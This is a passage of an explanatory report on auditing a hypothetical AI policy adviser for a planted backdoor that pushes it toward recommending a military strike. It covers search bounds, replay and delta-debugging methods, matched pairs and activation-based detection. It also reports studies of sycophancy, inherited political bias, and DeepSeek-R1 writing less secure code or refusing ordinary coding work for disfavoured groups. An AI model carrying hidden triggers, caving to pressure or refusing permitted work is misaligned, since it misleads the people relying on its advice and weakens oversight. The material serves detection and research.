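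That holds because the proof scatters the trigger at random across all possible inputs. The inputs that activate the backdoor then have nothing in common, so the answers to earlier queries don't help an investigator choose the next one. The inputs that activate a blockade trigger, however, share a subject. An investigator who saw a strange answer to one question about a closed port would ask more questions about ports.

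Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026), in *Auditing Near-Optimal Policies Can Be Exponentially Hard*, consider a list of M candidate triggers, of which at most one is real. They allow for chance in the model's answers, so one query may not settle whether a candidate is the trigger. Any test whose false-alarm and miss probabilities add up to no more than one third needs a number of queries of the order of

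M / β

Here β measures how much evidence a single run provides on average. Its technical name is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the answers to an ordinary candidate and the answers to the real trigger. For strike rates of 3% and 90%,

β = 0.03 ln(0.03/0.90) + 0.97 ln(0.97/0.10) ≈ 2.1

If the investigators suspect that the trigger is a single date and have 365 candidates, the proof implies that they need at least 8M/9β queries, or about 155. If the trigger raised the strike rate only from 3% to 10%, β would fall to about 0.037 and the minimum would rise to almost 8,900. A backdoor that only shifts the advice is therefore much harder to find than one that determines it, even when both have the same trigger.

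This bound assumes that each query tests one candidate. That is true of dates, because an input has only one current date, but each replay tests 56 three-part combinations at once. Dividing the 7,000 combinations by 2.1 gives more than 3,000 queries, but the covering array needs only 555 runs.

### Whether a backdoored model looks safe everywhere else

All of these lower bounds assume that the backdoored model behaves exactly like a safe one whenever the trigger is absent. If it doesn't, its ordinary answers contain clues that can guide a search. Srivastava relaxes a different assumption, about how distinctive the model's answers are when the trigger is present, and presents the result as a treatment of partial leakage. But that extension still requires identical behaviour when the trigger is absent, so it doesn't cover clues in ordinary answers. Srivastava acknowledges that the bounds concern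 worst-case models and do not imply that typical trained models have hidden conditions.

The assumption of identical behaviour is fairly accurate only for a backdoor trained on near misses. In a real model with a backdoor that favoured one politician, such training cut false activations from 22% to 1.5%. If a trigger requires three listed values, 1,000 random replays will include about 8 that contain all three and 96 that contain exactly two. At a rate of 22%, those 96 near misses would add about 21 strike recommendations, nearly three times as many as the trigger itself, which would greatly help the Tarsa investigators. At 1.5%, they would add only one or two, too few to notice among the 30 or so that occur by chance.

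How much a leak helps depends on what it reveals. Shihab and colleagues compare two artificial problems about policies, the rules by which a trained program chooses its actions. In one, each of 1,024 possible policies acts unusually on only one branch of its environment. An auditor needs 921 queries for a 90% chance of identifying the right policy. In the other, a program follows one of 3,432 equally short routes across an eight-by-eight grid. An auditor can identify the route in 14 queries by asking for the next move at each step. The second problem is far easier despite having more possibilities, because every answer rules out many of them.

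Hwang and Seok show the same thing with backdoors in image classifiers, programs that assign a label to a picture. They built two families of 48 possible models, in which each model had exactly one working trigger. For any given query, the number of models returning each label was the same in both families. Finding the working trigger took at most 5 queries in the first family and 15 in the second, because the wrong labels divided the remaining possibilities more evenly in the first. When the researchers recorded only whether a trigger had worked, both families needed up to 47 queries. Tests on trained classifiers confirmed the figures of 5 and 15.

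The Tarsa investigators should therefore read each recommendation in full instead of recording only whether it urged a strike. A recommendation that advises patience but dwells on Velmar's weakness may mean that the replayed input is close to the trigger condition. The investigators can't expect to reduce the number of queries as much as the experiment did, though, because Hwang and Seok assumed that the searcher had a full list of possible models and knew how each would answer every query, and nobody has such a list for a language model.

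### Starting from the input that produced the advice

The bounds describe how hard it is to find an input that activates the backdoor. After a disaster, investigators already have such an input in the recorded case, so they can start from it. If a trigger requires three listed values, a random input has a 1 in 125 chance of activating it. Keeping two of those values as recorded raises the chance to 1 in 5, and restoring the complete record makes activation certain.

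This advantage can defeat even the strongest of Srivastava's results, which uses cryptography. In that construction, only someone with the attacker's secret key can find, in a practical amount of time, an input that activates the backdoor. To activate it, Velmar would have to get a coded text into Tarsa's news feed on the day. The text would then be in the record, and the investigators could activate the backdoor by replaying it, without the key.

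They should first rerun the record unedited to confirm that the strike rate is high. They can then replace each of the eight parts in turn with a neutral value, leaving the other seven as recorded. With ten runs of each of these nine inputs, this takes 90 runs.

The results depend on how the trigger combines its cues. In one version of the case, the backdoor activates only when the date, the two countries and the alert level appear together. In another, any mention of a blockade activates it, and the news feed, a tool description and the deputy minister's remark all mention one. The table assumes that replacing a part has no other effect on the advice.

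| Part replaced with a neutral value | Strike rate if the date, parties and alert level must coincide | Strike rate if any mention of a blockade suffices |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 90% |
| Date | 3% | 90% |
| Parties to the dispute | 3% | 90% |
| Alert level | 3% | 90% |
| News feed | 90% | 90% |
| Tool list | 90% | 90% |
| System prompt | 90% | 90% |
| Official's stated view | 90% | 90% |
| Requested format | 90% | 90% |
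| News feed, tool list and official's view together | 90% | 3% |

When the cues must coincide, investigators can find all three with eight replacements, one for each part of the input, because removing any one cue switches the backdoor off. This works for any number of cues. A trigger that required all eight parts would be almost impossible to find from a neutral start, but with this method every replacement would switch it off. The replacements need to fall outside the condition. Changing 9 March to 10 March would reveal nothing if the trigger covered the whole month, so it is sensible to try two very different replacements for each part.

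When any one cue is enough, the same eight replacements reveal nothing, because two mentions of the blockade always remain. The investigators then have to replace groups of parts. With eight parts there are 255 possible groups, and they could test them all. If they treated each of the forty news reports as a separate part, there would be 47 parts and about 140 trillion groups.

The computer scientists Andreas Zeller and Ralf Hildebrandt developed delta debugging to simplify inputs that crash programs without testing every subset of the input. The method removes a large portion of the input and checks whether the program still crashes. If it does, the method discards that portion and continues with the rest. If every large removal stops the crash, it tries smaller ones. It finishes when removing any single remaining part would stop the crash.

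Applied to the blockade record, with neutral text in place of deletions, the method could go as follows:

1. Neutralise the date, parties, alert level and news feed. The strike rate stays at 90%, so the remaining four parts are enough.
2. Neutralise the tool list and system prompt as well. The rate is still 90%.
3. Neutralise the requested format too. Only the deputy minister's remark is left, and the rate is still 90%, so the remark is sufficient by itself.

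Other cues are also sufficient, and an investigator who stopped here would probably suspect sycophancy. The investigators next restore the other seven parts, leave out the remark and repeat the search. The rate is again 90%, and they trace it to the tool list. A third round, without the remark or the tool list, leads them to the news feed. When they leave out all three and restore everything else, the rate drops to 3%. In this order the work takes ten variants, or 100 runs at ten runs each, but a less lucky order would take more.

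At these rates, investigators who count five or more strikes in ten runs as a high rate will misjudge an active trigger by chance only about once in 7,000 variants. With a weaker backdoor, they would need many more runs for each decision, because one early mistake can misdirect the rest of the search.

A search may find cues other than the ones the attacker intended. Hwang and Seok point out that different triggers can activate the same backdoor, so they count a search as successful if it finds any trigger that works reliably. Such a trigger would be enough for Tarsa to show that some condition changes the advice, and to warn others who use the model. It would be weaker evidence about who planted the backdoor or which crisis they expected.

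This works only if the record is complete. If the software lost the original date and the trigger requires it, the unedited replay will have a strike rate of 3%, and so will all eight replacements. The investigators can't find a cause by removing parts from an input that no longer produces the effect, so they have to search for the missing value. If they know that only the date is missing, they can restore everything else and try dates one by one, the search that Shihab and colleagues' bound describes. If they don't know what is missing, they have to search every part, including any that nobody thought to list.

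A trigger with several sufficient cues is easier to reproduce from an incomplete record, although it is harder to isolate by changing one part at a time. The investigators could lose the tool list and half of the news reports, and the deputy minister's remark would still activate the backdoor.

### What an unsuccessful search is worth

If the record is incomplete and the search finds nothing, whether the government can trust the model depends on how likely a backdoor was before the search and how many of the possible trigger conditions the search covered.

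If p is the probability of a backdoor before the search, and c is the probability that the search would have found the trigger if there were one, the probability after finding nothing is

p(1 − c) / (1 − pc)

With the base rate assumed earlier, the probability of a backdoor after a single bad recommendation was just under 3%. Suppose doubts about the model's supplier have raised this to 5%, and the search covered 20% of the possible triggers. Out of 1,000 such cases, 50 involve a backdoor. The search finds 10 of these and misses 40, and it also finds nothing in the other 950 cases. If the search finds nothing, the probability of a backdoor is therefore 40 in 990, or about 4%.

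| Share of possible triggers covered | Probability of a backdoor after finding nothing |
|---|---|
| 0% | 5.0% |
| 20% | 4.0% |
| 50% | 2.6% |
| 80% | 1.0% |
| 99% | 0.05% |

Repeating the same replays would hardly change the result, but a second search of equal size that covered entirely different triggers would raise the total to 40% and lower the probability to about 3%.

The share covered is the investigators' estimate of how likely it is that an attacker would have chosen one of the triggers they tested, and it is easy to set too high. Testing all 7,000 three-part combinations on their list does not make it 100%, because the attacker may have chosen a trigger that is not on the list. A report that gives only the number of replays leaves this estimate out.

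## Telling a trigger from sycophancy, inherited bias and honest judgment

Suppose the Tarsa investigators replace every mention of the blockade with a routine week at sea, and the rate at which the adviser recommends a strike falls from 90% to 3%. They have found a condition that changes the advice, but they can't yet call it a trigger, because a blockade gives an adviser more reason to consider military action than a routine week does.

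A meaningless string would be easier to judge. It gives an adviser no reason to change its mind, so if adding one to the record raised the strike rate by 87 points, something would have to be wrong with the model. A real crisis ought to change the advice, and a replay measures only a total:

Change in strike rate = sound response to the facts + effect of any trigger, sycophancy or bias

The string should not change the advice at all, so any change is suspect. A blockade can justify a change, but nobody knows how large it should be. Jensen and colleagues did not assign correct answers to their nuclear scenarios, partly because experts can disagree widely about such decisions.

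### Matched pairs

Investigators can also bring the sound response close to zero for a real crisis by writing a matched pair, two versions of the case that differ only in a detail irrelevant to the decision. A sound adviser should therefore recommend a strike equally often in both.

| Detail that changes | Matched version | What has to stay the same |
|---|---|---|
| Date | Every date in the record moves forward by two months | The weather, and the time left before mediators arrive |
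| Countries | Tarsa and Velmar get new names | Their forces, allies and past conduct, stated in the text |
| Kind of crisis | Velmar shuts an undersea fuel pipeline instead of the port | The days of supplies left and the number of Velmar's ships nearby |
| Speaker | A transport official of equal rank makes the remark | The remark itself |

Suppose the model recommends a strike in 90% of runs of the blockade version and 5% of runs of the pipeline version. If Tarsa would run out of fuel on the same day in both, honest judgment can hardly explain the gap. A rate of 90% in both would rule out a trigger limited to blockades, but not one that covers any threat to Tarsa's supplies.

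The method needs careful controls. For *Poli-Bias*, Abboud, Djuhera and colleagues (2026) wrote 61 scenarios in which one country breaks international law against another, then swapped the two countries and kept every other fact the same, including the year and the places. They gave both versions to seven open-weight models, and a judging model scored how unequally each pair of answers treated the two countries, from 0 to 15. Half of the country pairs were rivals, such as India and Pakistan. The rest were controls, either invented countries or real ones with no recent conflict, such as France and Germany.

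All seven models treated rivals less evenly than controls, by 0.50 to 2.11 points. The researchers also measured how much the answers differed when they reworded only the first line of the prompt. In a sample of the rival pairs, rewording alone gave a score of 2.54 and swapping the countries gave 3.78. Without the rewording control, an investigator would have overstated the effect of the swap about threefold.

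Swapping real countries also tests what a model has learned about them. In 22.3% of rival pairs, one of the models, Qwen3.5-122B, rejected the scenario's premise for one country but not the other. Abboud and colleagues suggest that a model that has learned which country invaded the other treats the reversed story as implausible and corrects it. When they told this model to accept the stated facts, its score fell by about 1.1 points. In Tarsa's case, if Velmar had a long history of closing foreign ports, the adviser could give different advice when Tarsa was the aggressor simply because that version was implausible.

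### Why unequal treatment of states may be sound

When researchers test a model for bias about people, they usually assume that an unbiased model gives the same answer when only a name or nationality changes. Choi, Choi and Jang (2026), in *Multi-Test Nation Bias Benchmarking of LLMs with Explicit Unbiased Baselines*, argue that this is the wrong standard for states, which differ in their interests and conduct. They define bias as the distance between how a model portrays a country and the country's record, which they take from 722 UN Security Council documents.

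In one test, the researchers took resolutions that had passed, told models that each had failed because one of the five permanent members vetoed it, and asked which member had most likely done so. The models' answers concentrated on Russia. Across five tests, four fairly small models leaned against China and Russia and towards the United States, Britain and France, compared with the record.

*Estimating the Geopolitical Preferences of Large Language Models* (2026) uses a different method and reaches a result that seems almost opposite. It places models on the same scale as states by using votes in the UN General Assembly. Of the five permanent members of the Security Council, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet and Gemini came closest to Russia, DeepSeek came closest to France, and every model was farthest from the United States. Both results can be right, because a model can be negative about Russia and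 still agree with many resolutions that Russia supports. But the difference between them means that investigators can't look up a model's "country bias" and subtract it from the strike rate in Tarsa.

Advice on the use of force also varies by country. Jensen and colleagues gave models identical escalation scenarios, changing only which state was making the decision. The models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 31% of answers for North Korea and 10% for the United States. The researchers warn that "actor differences are not bias", since some states do threaten early nuclear use. In a smaller check of the models' explanations, a quarter of the answers for China cited its policy of not using nuclear weapons first.

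Models that nobody has reported as backdoored can thus show a gap of 21 points between two countries. If renaming Velmar lowered the strike rate in Tarsa from 90% to 70%, the natural explanation would be inherited bias or a sound reading of Velmar's record. A fall to 3% would be much harder to explain that way, especially if the text fully described Velmar's forces and past conduct under either name.

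### The DeepSeek-R1 case

Coding tasks avoid much of this difficulty, because the customer's politics should not affect whether a program is secure. For *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), the US security company CrowdStrike tested the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 on 50 coding tasks. Its researchers added irrelevant phrases to the system prompt, such as "for a financial institution based in Tibet". They ran every task five times with each of 121 configurations of phrases, including one with no phrase, which produced 250 answers per configuration and 30,250 in all. Another model scored the security of each answer from 1 to 5.

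Vulnerable code appeared in 19% of the answers when the prompt had no added phrase, and in 27.2% (68 of 250) when it mentioned an industrial control system based in Tibet. The increase is 8.2 percentage points, or 43% of the original rate, which CrowdStrike describes as almost 50%. The company also found significantly less secure code when prompts mentioned the Uyghurs or Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China, but published no rates for them.

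More strikingly, DeepSeek-R1 refused to write code for Falun Gong in 45% of cases, while Western models almost always wrote it. Sometimes R1 worked out a detailed plan in its reasoning and then declined to help. The researchers had run the model's weights directly, without the filters in DeepSeek's app, so the refusals came from the model itself.

From outside, this looks like a semantic trigger, because a subject changes the model's behaviour and a standard test of coding ability would never mention that subject. But CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained the model to write insecure code. Chinese rules require AI services to "adhere to core socialist values", and the company suggests that training R1 to comply may have led it to associate certain groups with bad things in general. The worse code would then be a side effect and an example of emergent misalignment, in which training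 a model in one narrow area makes it behave badly in others. CrowdStrike says it lacks the information to establish the cause.

If that explanation is right, the insecure code is an inherited bias. OECD's *DeepSeek AI Generates Flawed Code for Disfavored Groups* (2025), an entry in a database of AI incidents, lists the Islamic State among the groups that received worse code, which fits the explanation fairly well. Many governments besides China's regard that group as an enemy, so the model may have been reacting to disapproval in general.

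CrowdStrike also says that such political biases were somewhat easy to anticipate. Its researchers could draw up a short list of subjects sensitive to the Chinese government and test those. The Tarsa investigators would have no such list for a trigger chosen by an unknown attacker, so they would face the much longer search described earlier.

The published comparison changes two things at once, so it isn't a proper matched pair. One prompt mentions an industrial control system and Tibet, and the other mentions neither. *A.S.E 2.0* (2026), a study of the security of AI-written code, warns that security-themed text may change a model's code even when it is irrelevant to the task. The words "industrial control system" might therefore change the code by themselves. The right comparison prompt would mention an industrial control system with no stated location, or one in the United States. The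 company's list of phrases includes both, but the company didn't publish their rates.

### How strong the numbers are

Treat the 250 answers in each configuration as independent. The standard error of the difference, which measures how much it would typically vary by chance, is then

√[(0.19 × 0.81 + 0.272 × 0.728) / 250] ≈ 0.0375

The difference of 0.082 is about 2.2 standard errors. A gap at least this large in either direction would arise by chance about 3% of the time, which is below the usual 5% threshold for a single comparison.

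CrowdStrike could make 120 such comparisons, one for each configuration with an added phrase. If none of the phrases had an effect, chance alone would produce an increase this large in one or two of them on average. A standard correction divides the 5% threshold by 120, so a result has to reach about 3.5 standard errors. To meet that threshold, the rate of vulnerable code for the Tibetan control system would have had to be about 33%.

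Uren (2025), in *DeepSeek and Musk's Grok Both Toe the Party Line*, wonders whether the company was "cherry-picking particularly egregious results", because its report gives a figure for one very specific scenario and none for Taiwan, Hong Kong or other Tibetan customers. If the company chose the scenario because the figure was high, the true effect is probably smaller than 8.2 points.

The experiment was also rather small for an effect of this size. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 19% to 27.2% at the 5% threshold, researchers need the following number of runs in each configuration:

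n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.19 × 0.81 + 0.272 × 0.728) / 0.082² ≈ 410

With 250 runs in each, the chance is about 59%. To have an 80% chance after correcting for 120 comparisons, they would need about 1,000 runs in each.

Pooling related configurations would make much smaller gaps detectable. The list of phrases gives exactly 121 configurations if the researchers combined 12 general settings with 9 places or groups, counting "none" as an option in each list, and tested 13 named organisations separately. Tibet would then appear in 12 configurations, with 3,000 answers in total, and another 3,000 answers would use the same settings with no place or group. Comparing these two sets would give an 80% chance of detecting a gap of only 3 points. If the 8.2-point gap held across all 12 settings, it would be about 7.6 standard errors and would easily remain significant after the correction. CrowdStrike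 could do this calculation without running the model again.

Pooling makes narrow conditions harder to detect. If only the combination of Tibet and an industrial control system mattered, the average gap across the 12 settings would be about 0.7 points, and the pooled test would probably miss it. For the same reason, the test would probably miss a backdoor that needs two conditions together.

The assumption of independence is also doubtful, because each configuration repeats the same 50 tasks five times. If the five runs of a task always agreed, the gap would amount to about four tasks changing from secure to insecure. Four changes would all go in the same direction by chance one time in eight. But comparing the two configurations task by task removes differences in difficulty, which could make the evidence stronger than 2.2 standard errors. To address this, Jensen and colleagues treat each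 scenario as the unit of analysis and shuffle the labels within it to see what chance would produce. The Tarsa investigators should do the same if they write several matched pairs and run each many times.

The judging model is a smaller worry. A human reviewer scored 85 of the answers, and the judge was right about whether the code was vulnerable in 91% of them. Random mistakes make a gap look smaller. If the judge were 91% accurate on secure and insecure code alike, a measured gap of 8.2 points would imply a real one of about 10. But mistakes that depended on the word "Tibet" could create a false gap. CrowdStrike reports no test for this, whereas Abboud and colleagues hid the countries' names from their own judge and found that its scores hardly changed.

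These doubts don't apply to the refusals, because a rate of 45% is more than 14 standard errors above zero even with only 250 answers.

### Attempts to repeat the result

*Unsuccessful attempt at getting DeepSeek-R1 to generate more vulnerable code*, by gersonkroiz, describes an independent attempt to reproduce the insecure code, which failed. The team tried several sets of tasks and ways of grading, including a prompt about an invented water-treatment company devoted to Falun Gong. In one experiment, the grader marked 85% of the code as vulnerable with no political phrase in the prompt, which left little room for a phrase to raise the rate. That figure is also so far from the original team's 19% that the two teams can't have been measuring the same thing. gersonkroiz notes that the original report omits many design details and that the replication team had no background in security, so the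 failure is only weak evidence against the original finding.

The evidence for the political side of R1's behaviour is firmer. *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) compares R1 with mostly Western models on 100 questions about subjects sensitive in China and 100 about those sensitive in the United States. R1's answers differed markedly from the others on the Chinese subjects but not on the American ones. A copy of R1 hosted by Amazon showed no such difference, which suggests that how a company deploys a model can matter as much as which model it is.

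Newer models show similar patterns. In *InfoOps Bench* (2026), DeepSeek V4 Flash complied with 96% of requests about harmless claims but only 18% of those about factual criticism of China. For another Chinese model, Kimi K3, compliance fell by 64 percentage points, partly because the provider's filter blocked 55 of 200 prompts before the model could answer. Investigators who query a model through its provider could easily mistake such a filter for a trigger in the weights.

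### What each explanation predicts

The investigators can run five kinds of test on the Tarsa record: reversing the official's view, changing the topic while keeping the stakes, changing the date, trying inputs that almost match the suspected trigger, and giving the same input to a sibling model. A sibling model shares most of the suspect model's training but not the stage at which someone may have tampered with it. It could be the same model before the last round of fine-tuning.

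| Explanation | Reversing the user's view | Changing the topic, same stakes | Changing the date | Near misses | Sibling model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Implanted trigger | No change | Strike rate collapses if the topic is the trigger | Strike rate collapses if the date is the trigger | Rate drops sharply just outside the condition | Sibling stays near 3% |
| Sycophancy | Advice follows the view | No change | No change | No change while the view stays the same | Sibling follows the view too |
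| Inherited bias | No change | Rate falls as the subject moves away from the bias | No change | Rate falls gradually | Sibling shares the bias |
| Honest judgment | No change unless the view adds information | No change | No change unless the date matters | Advice follows the stakes | Sibling mostly agrees, for similar reasons |

Each column of the table has known exceptions, and several of them make an untampered model look backdoored or a backdoored model look untampered. Without these exceptions, five tests would usually be enough.

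### The user's view

Ordinary sycophancy depends on who is speaking and which way they push. In *Do Social Influence Pressures Move LLM Agents?*, Wang (2026) had models act as senior associates on an audit team and estimate a figure in a company's accounts, such as the amount to set aside for unpaid debts. Someone then told the model, without giving a reason, that its estimate was too high or too low, and the model answered again. The analysis covers 9,050 of these second answers from models in the GPT-6, Claude 5.5, Gemma 4 and Qwen3.8 families, in 12 settings.

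An objection from the model's superior significantly moved the average estimate in 9 of the 12 settings. Objections from a colleague and from a reviewer at another firm each did so in 7, though the colleague's count fell to 3 after Wang corrected for testing 12 settings at once. But when the client's finance chief pushed for the figure that suited the client, the GPT-6 models, Claude Opus and Claude Sonnet did not give way in any trial.

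GPT-6 and Claude Opus also moved almost only towards the more cautious estimate, whoever objected. If Tarsa's adviser is like them, it might give way to an official who urges patience and ignore one who urges a strike. Investigators who only added or removed the deputy minister's hawkish remark would then find no sycophancy. Investigators who varied the speaker might see the advice change for a superior but not for an interested outsider, and mistake this for a backdoor triggered by the user's role.

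A changed answer can also be a reasonable response to evidence. Before anyone objected, Wang gave the models the client's explanation, either alone or with three supporting documents. The documents moved the average estimate towards the client's figure by 9 to 70% of the gap between the two sides. A neutral request to confirm or revise the answer barely changed the estimate in ten settings. The Tarsa investigators can use the same controls: an opinion alone, an opinion with evidence, and a neutral request to check the advice.

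They should word the opinion in several ways. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) cites an experiment in which that question alone reversed 46% of models' answers, and another in which phrasing the user's input as a question instead of an assertion substantially changed measured sycophancy. The user's identity may matter less than what they say. In the experiments by Abboud and colleagues, stating a user's nationality often changed the answers, but the net shift in favour of the user's country was small, between 0.03 and 0.12, and significant for only one of seven models.

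The first column of the table fails completely if the planted behaviour is itself sycophancy. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, trained small models to correct a user's mistakes normally but to agree with them when a particular phrase was present. A version for Tarsa might produce these strike rates, which are invented:

| | Trigger present | Trigger absent |
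|---|---|---|
| Official favours a strike | 90% | 10% |
| Official favours waiting | 3% | 3% |

With the original record, reversing the official's view changes the strike rate by 87 points, so the investigators conclude that the adviser is sycophantic. Its behaviour is sycophantic, but a backdoor trigger causes it. They would find the trigger only by repeating the reversal under a different date or topic, where the effect shrinks to 7 points.

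### Topic, date and near misses

If the strike rate collapses when the topic changes, a narrow inherited bias explains it as well as a trigger does. For example, DeepSeek-R1's refusals depend heavily on the topic, but nobody has shown that anyone implanted them as a backdoor. An implanted slant can also be mistaken for an inherited one, since most of the topic slants that Das and colleagues implanted were mild enough to pass for inherited bias.

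Dates can affect a model's answers without a date trigger, as the reruns by Zahran and colleagues showed. Abboud and colleagues found a different reason for this. When they moved their scenarios from the future to 2023, unequal treatment rose by 1.19 points for Qwen3.5-397B and 0.68 for MiniMax-M2.7, and the models' answers more often included the objection that one version of the events had never happened. If the Tarsa investigators move the blockade to a year covered by the model's training data, the model's advice may change because the blockade conflicts with that data.

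Untampered models can change their behavior sharply when a condition is met, even though such a change seems like the best sign of a backdoor. Chupilkin (2026), in *Geopolitical alignment*, asked four models to rate two technical policies from 0 to 100, and randomly described each policy as supported by the United States, the European Union, China or Russia. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet and Gemini gave lower ratings when the supporter was China or Russia. DeepSeek showed no clear difference until Chupilkin asked for a short justification with the score.

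| Supporter of the policy | DeepSeek's rating, number only | DeepSeek's rating, with a justification |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 85.2 | 74.8 |
| European Union | 83.5 | 74.5 |
| China | 84.8 | 61.5 |
| Russia | 81.0 | 47.8 |

An investigator could reasonably call this a bias against Russia that a change of format switches on, which sounds like a contextual trigger. Each figure comes from only 20 answers, but Russia's 33-point fall is much too large to be noise. In Tarsa, asking for a one-page recommendation could have a similar effect on an ordinary model.

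Conversely, a real backdoor may have no sharp boundary between inputs that activate it and inputs that don't. The political backdoor trained without near misses activated in 22% of cases that didn't meet its condition, so its behaviour would fade gradually, as the table predicts for an inherited bias. A backdoor's output can also look innocent. One backdoor built by Haselhorst and colleagues needs a claimed federal role and a policy question, and it responds with a slant towards redistributing wealth. Someone who saw a single answer would take it for an ordinary political opinion.

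### Sibling models

A difference between the suspect model and its sibling does not by itself show tampering. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) measured 13 models from five families at successive stages of training. The tendency to abandon an answer when the user objects was largely absent before the models were trained as assistants and present in all of them afterwards. If the Tarsa investigators use a version from before assistant training as the sibling, it may ignore the deputy minister's remark and recommend patience. The deployed model would then look tampered with, even though ordinary assistant training would explain the difference.

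Finished models from the same developer can differ just as much in their biases. In *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), DeepSeek R1 passed none of ten questions about Taiwan's sovereignty, while the earlier DeepSeek Chat passed five of them in Chinese. Ten questions are enough to show a difference but too few to measure it precisely.

Models from different developers are even worse comparisons. Jensen and colleagues compared eight models on escalation and found significant differences in 27 of the 28 pairs. In *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026), which simulates a dispute over Greenland, Chinese and Western models escalated in systematically different ways. However, all eight models in that study escalated more when the researchers primed them with coercion.

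Agreement between related models doesn't rule out a backdoor either. If the tampering happened before the two models diverged, both carry the backdoor. Training one model on another's answers can also transfer a behaviour. CrowdStrike tested a smaller model that DeepSeek had trained on R1's answers, and its biases were often more extreme than R1's.

### Combining the tests

Since no single column is decisive, the investigators have to ask how much more likely each result is with a trigger than without one. On the base rate assumed earlier, the probability that a trigger caused the bad advice starts at 2.9%. Suppose that the strike rate drops sharply just outside the blockade condition in 80% of backdoored models but only 8% of sound ones. These rates are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones. Seeing such a drop would raise the probability to about 23%.

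A second result that favoured a trigger by the same factor of ten would raise the probability of a trigger to 75%, but only if the two tests could fail for different reasons. A sound model with a narrow bias about blockades would produce a sharp drop for near misses and another when the topic changed. The same bias would explain both results, so the second would add very little evidence. A test with a new pair of countries, or one that reversed the official's view under several dates, would add more than another variation on the port.

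Even a perfect set of tests couldn't distinguish a planted trigger from an accidental bias that responds to exactly the same inputs, because a model with either one would give the same answers at the same rates in every replay. Investigators could learn how the behavior arose only from the supplier's training data and records, or perhaps from traces that the training left in the weights.

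## Looking for the condition inside the model

Replays show only a model's answers. If Tarsa's government saved the adviser's weights, investigators can also inspect those weights and the model's internal activity. This white-box access may let them find signs of a backdoor without knowing what triggers it.

Some methods scan the whole model for subjects or phrases that it treats unusually. They don't need the incident record, so they can still work if the original date or part of the news feed is missing. Other methods check whether the model processed the recorded input abnormally, so they need a complete record.

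### Training a second model to imitate the suspect

A language model processes text in a series of layers, each of which represents the text so far as a long list of numbers called activations. A backdoored model has to compute whether the trigger condition holds, and this extra computation should show in its activations. But the activations of any two models also differ for reasons unrelated to backdoors.

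Haselhorst and colleagues remove most of the innocent differences with activation-matched fine-tuning. They start from an anchor, a public model that they assume to be clean, and give it and the suspect several thousand prompts from ordinary chatbot conversations. They then adjust the anchor's weights to make this quantity as small as possible:

Mismatch = average over prompts x of Σₗ ‖hₗ(anchor, x) − hₗ(suspect, x)‖²

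Here hₗ is the list of activations at layer l, and the sum covers all the layers. The researchers scale each layer's difference by the size of the suspect's activations, because the later layers have much larger activations and would otherwise dominate the sum.

The ordinary prompts are very unlikely to contain the trigger. The anchor therefore learns to imitate the suspect's ordinary processing, but not the way it recognises the trigger. The researchers next give both models new prompts and compute an anomaly score for each one, in two versions:

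Distance score(x) = Σₗ ‖hₗ(anchor, x) − hₗ(suspect, x)‖

Direction score(x) = Σₗ [1 − cos(hₗ(anchor, x), hₗ(suspect, x))]

The cosine is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction, so the direction score is zero if the models' activations point in the same direction at every layer. The direction score usually separated triggers from ordinary prompts more clearly than the other score. Both scores use the activations at the end of the prompt, before the suspect model writes anything.

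The researchers had Claude Opus 4.7 write the new prompts in 518 groups of ten, each on one subject or kind of request. They didn't tell it that any backdoor existed, and they used the same groups for every suspect model. In the model with the Harry Potter backdoor, the group about Harry Potter scored about 6 standard deviations above the average group, and a group expressing obsession with other fictional franchises scored about 3. Neither group activates the backdoor, which requires obsessive enthusiasm for Harry Potter in particular. An auditor who saw both groups near the top of the list could guess that the trigger combines the two.

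This spread to neighbouring subjects makes the method useful, because the investigators in Tarsa wouldn't have to reproduce the crisis exactly. If the backdoor responds to blockades, a general question about closed ports might score highly even though the model answers it sensibly. Across eight backdoored models, prompts that contained the trigger scored between 7 and 205 standard deviations above ordinary ones.

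### A trigger with two conditions

The lowest of those eight results came from the backdoor that requires both a claimed federal role and a policy question. Prompts that met both conditions scored 7.0, and near misses scored 3.7. The two conditions also appeared separately in the prompt groups. Prompts about education policy scored 3.1, questions that assume particular political views scored 2.8, and prompts whose writers claim to be civil rights lawyers scored 3.0.

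A search that starts from a neutral input and changes one part at a time would miss this trigger, because neither condition alone reliably activates the backdoor. But the anomaly score responds to each condition separately. If Tarsa's trigger needs a blockade and an alert level of four, prompts about blockades and about alert levels might both stand out, and the investigators could then test them together.

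However, these scores are not very high for a list of 518 groups. If the scores follow a bell curve, one or two groups will exceed 2.8 by chance. An auditor would have to notice that several high-scoring groups concern politics and official roles, which is easier for someone who already knows the answer. Haselhorst and colleagues also measured how well the ranking put relevant groups near the top, on a scale where 1 is perfect. Over the first ten places, the ranking scored 0.32 for this backdoor, compared with 0.02 for a random order and 0.54 to 0.74 for the other three backdoors the researchers built.

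### Whether the method needs a guess

Haselhorst and colleagues say their method assumes no knowledge of the trigger or the behaviour, which is true of the training and the scoring. But the list of prompts has to include something close to the trigger, and in these tests the researchers specified a few groups of such prompts by hand. They argue that any large collection of ordinary prompts would contain similar ones.

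One control partly addresses this objection. Groups close to one model's trigger generally did not score highly in models with unrelated backdoors, so the hand-specified groups were not just prompts that any model would process strangely. But the control cannot show whether someone who knew nothing about the triggers would have included those groups. The researchers acknowledge that a better test would use a large, general collection of prompts, with every prompt labelled for its relevance to each backdoor.

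Investigators therefore have to guess less than in a replay search, but they still have to guess. A general list might well include Harry Potter but is less likely to include a naval blockade of a small island state. Tarsa's investigators could add several hundred groups about crises, weapons, alliances and trade, but they would still miss a trigger with no close neighbour on the list.

The method also works poorly for meaningless strings, which have no neighbouring subjects. In two models where a secret string unlocks harmful answers, the highest-scoring groups were requests for help with cyberattacks, explosives and the like. This suggested that someone had tampered with the models' refusals, but it didn't reveal the string. None of the test models had a date trigger, so nobody knows whether 8 March would score highly in a model that responds to 9 March.

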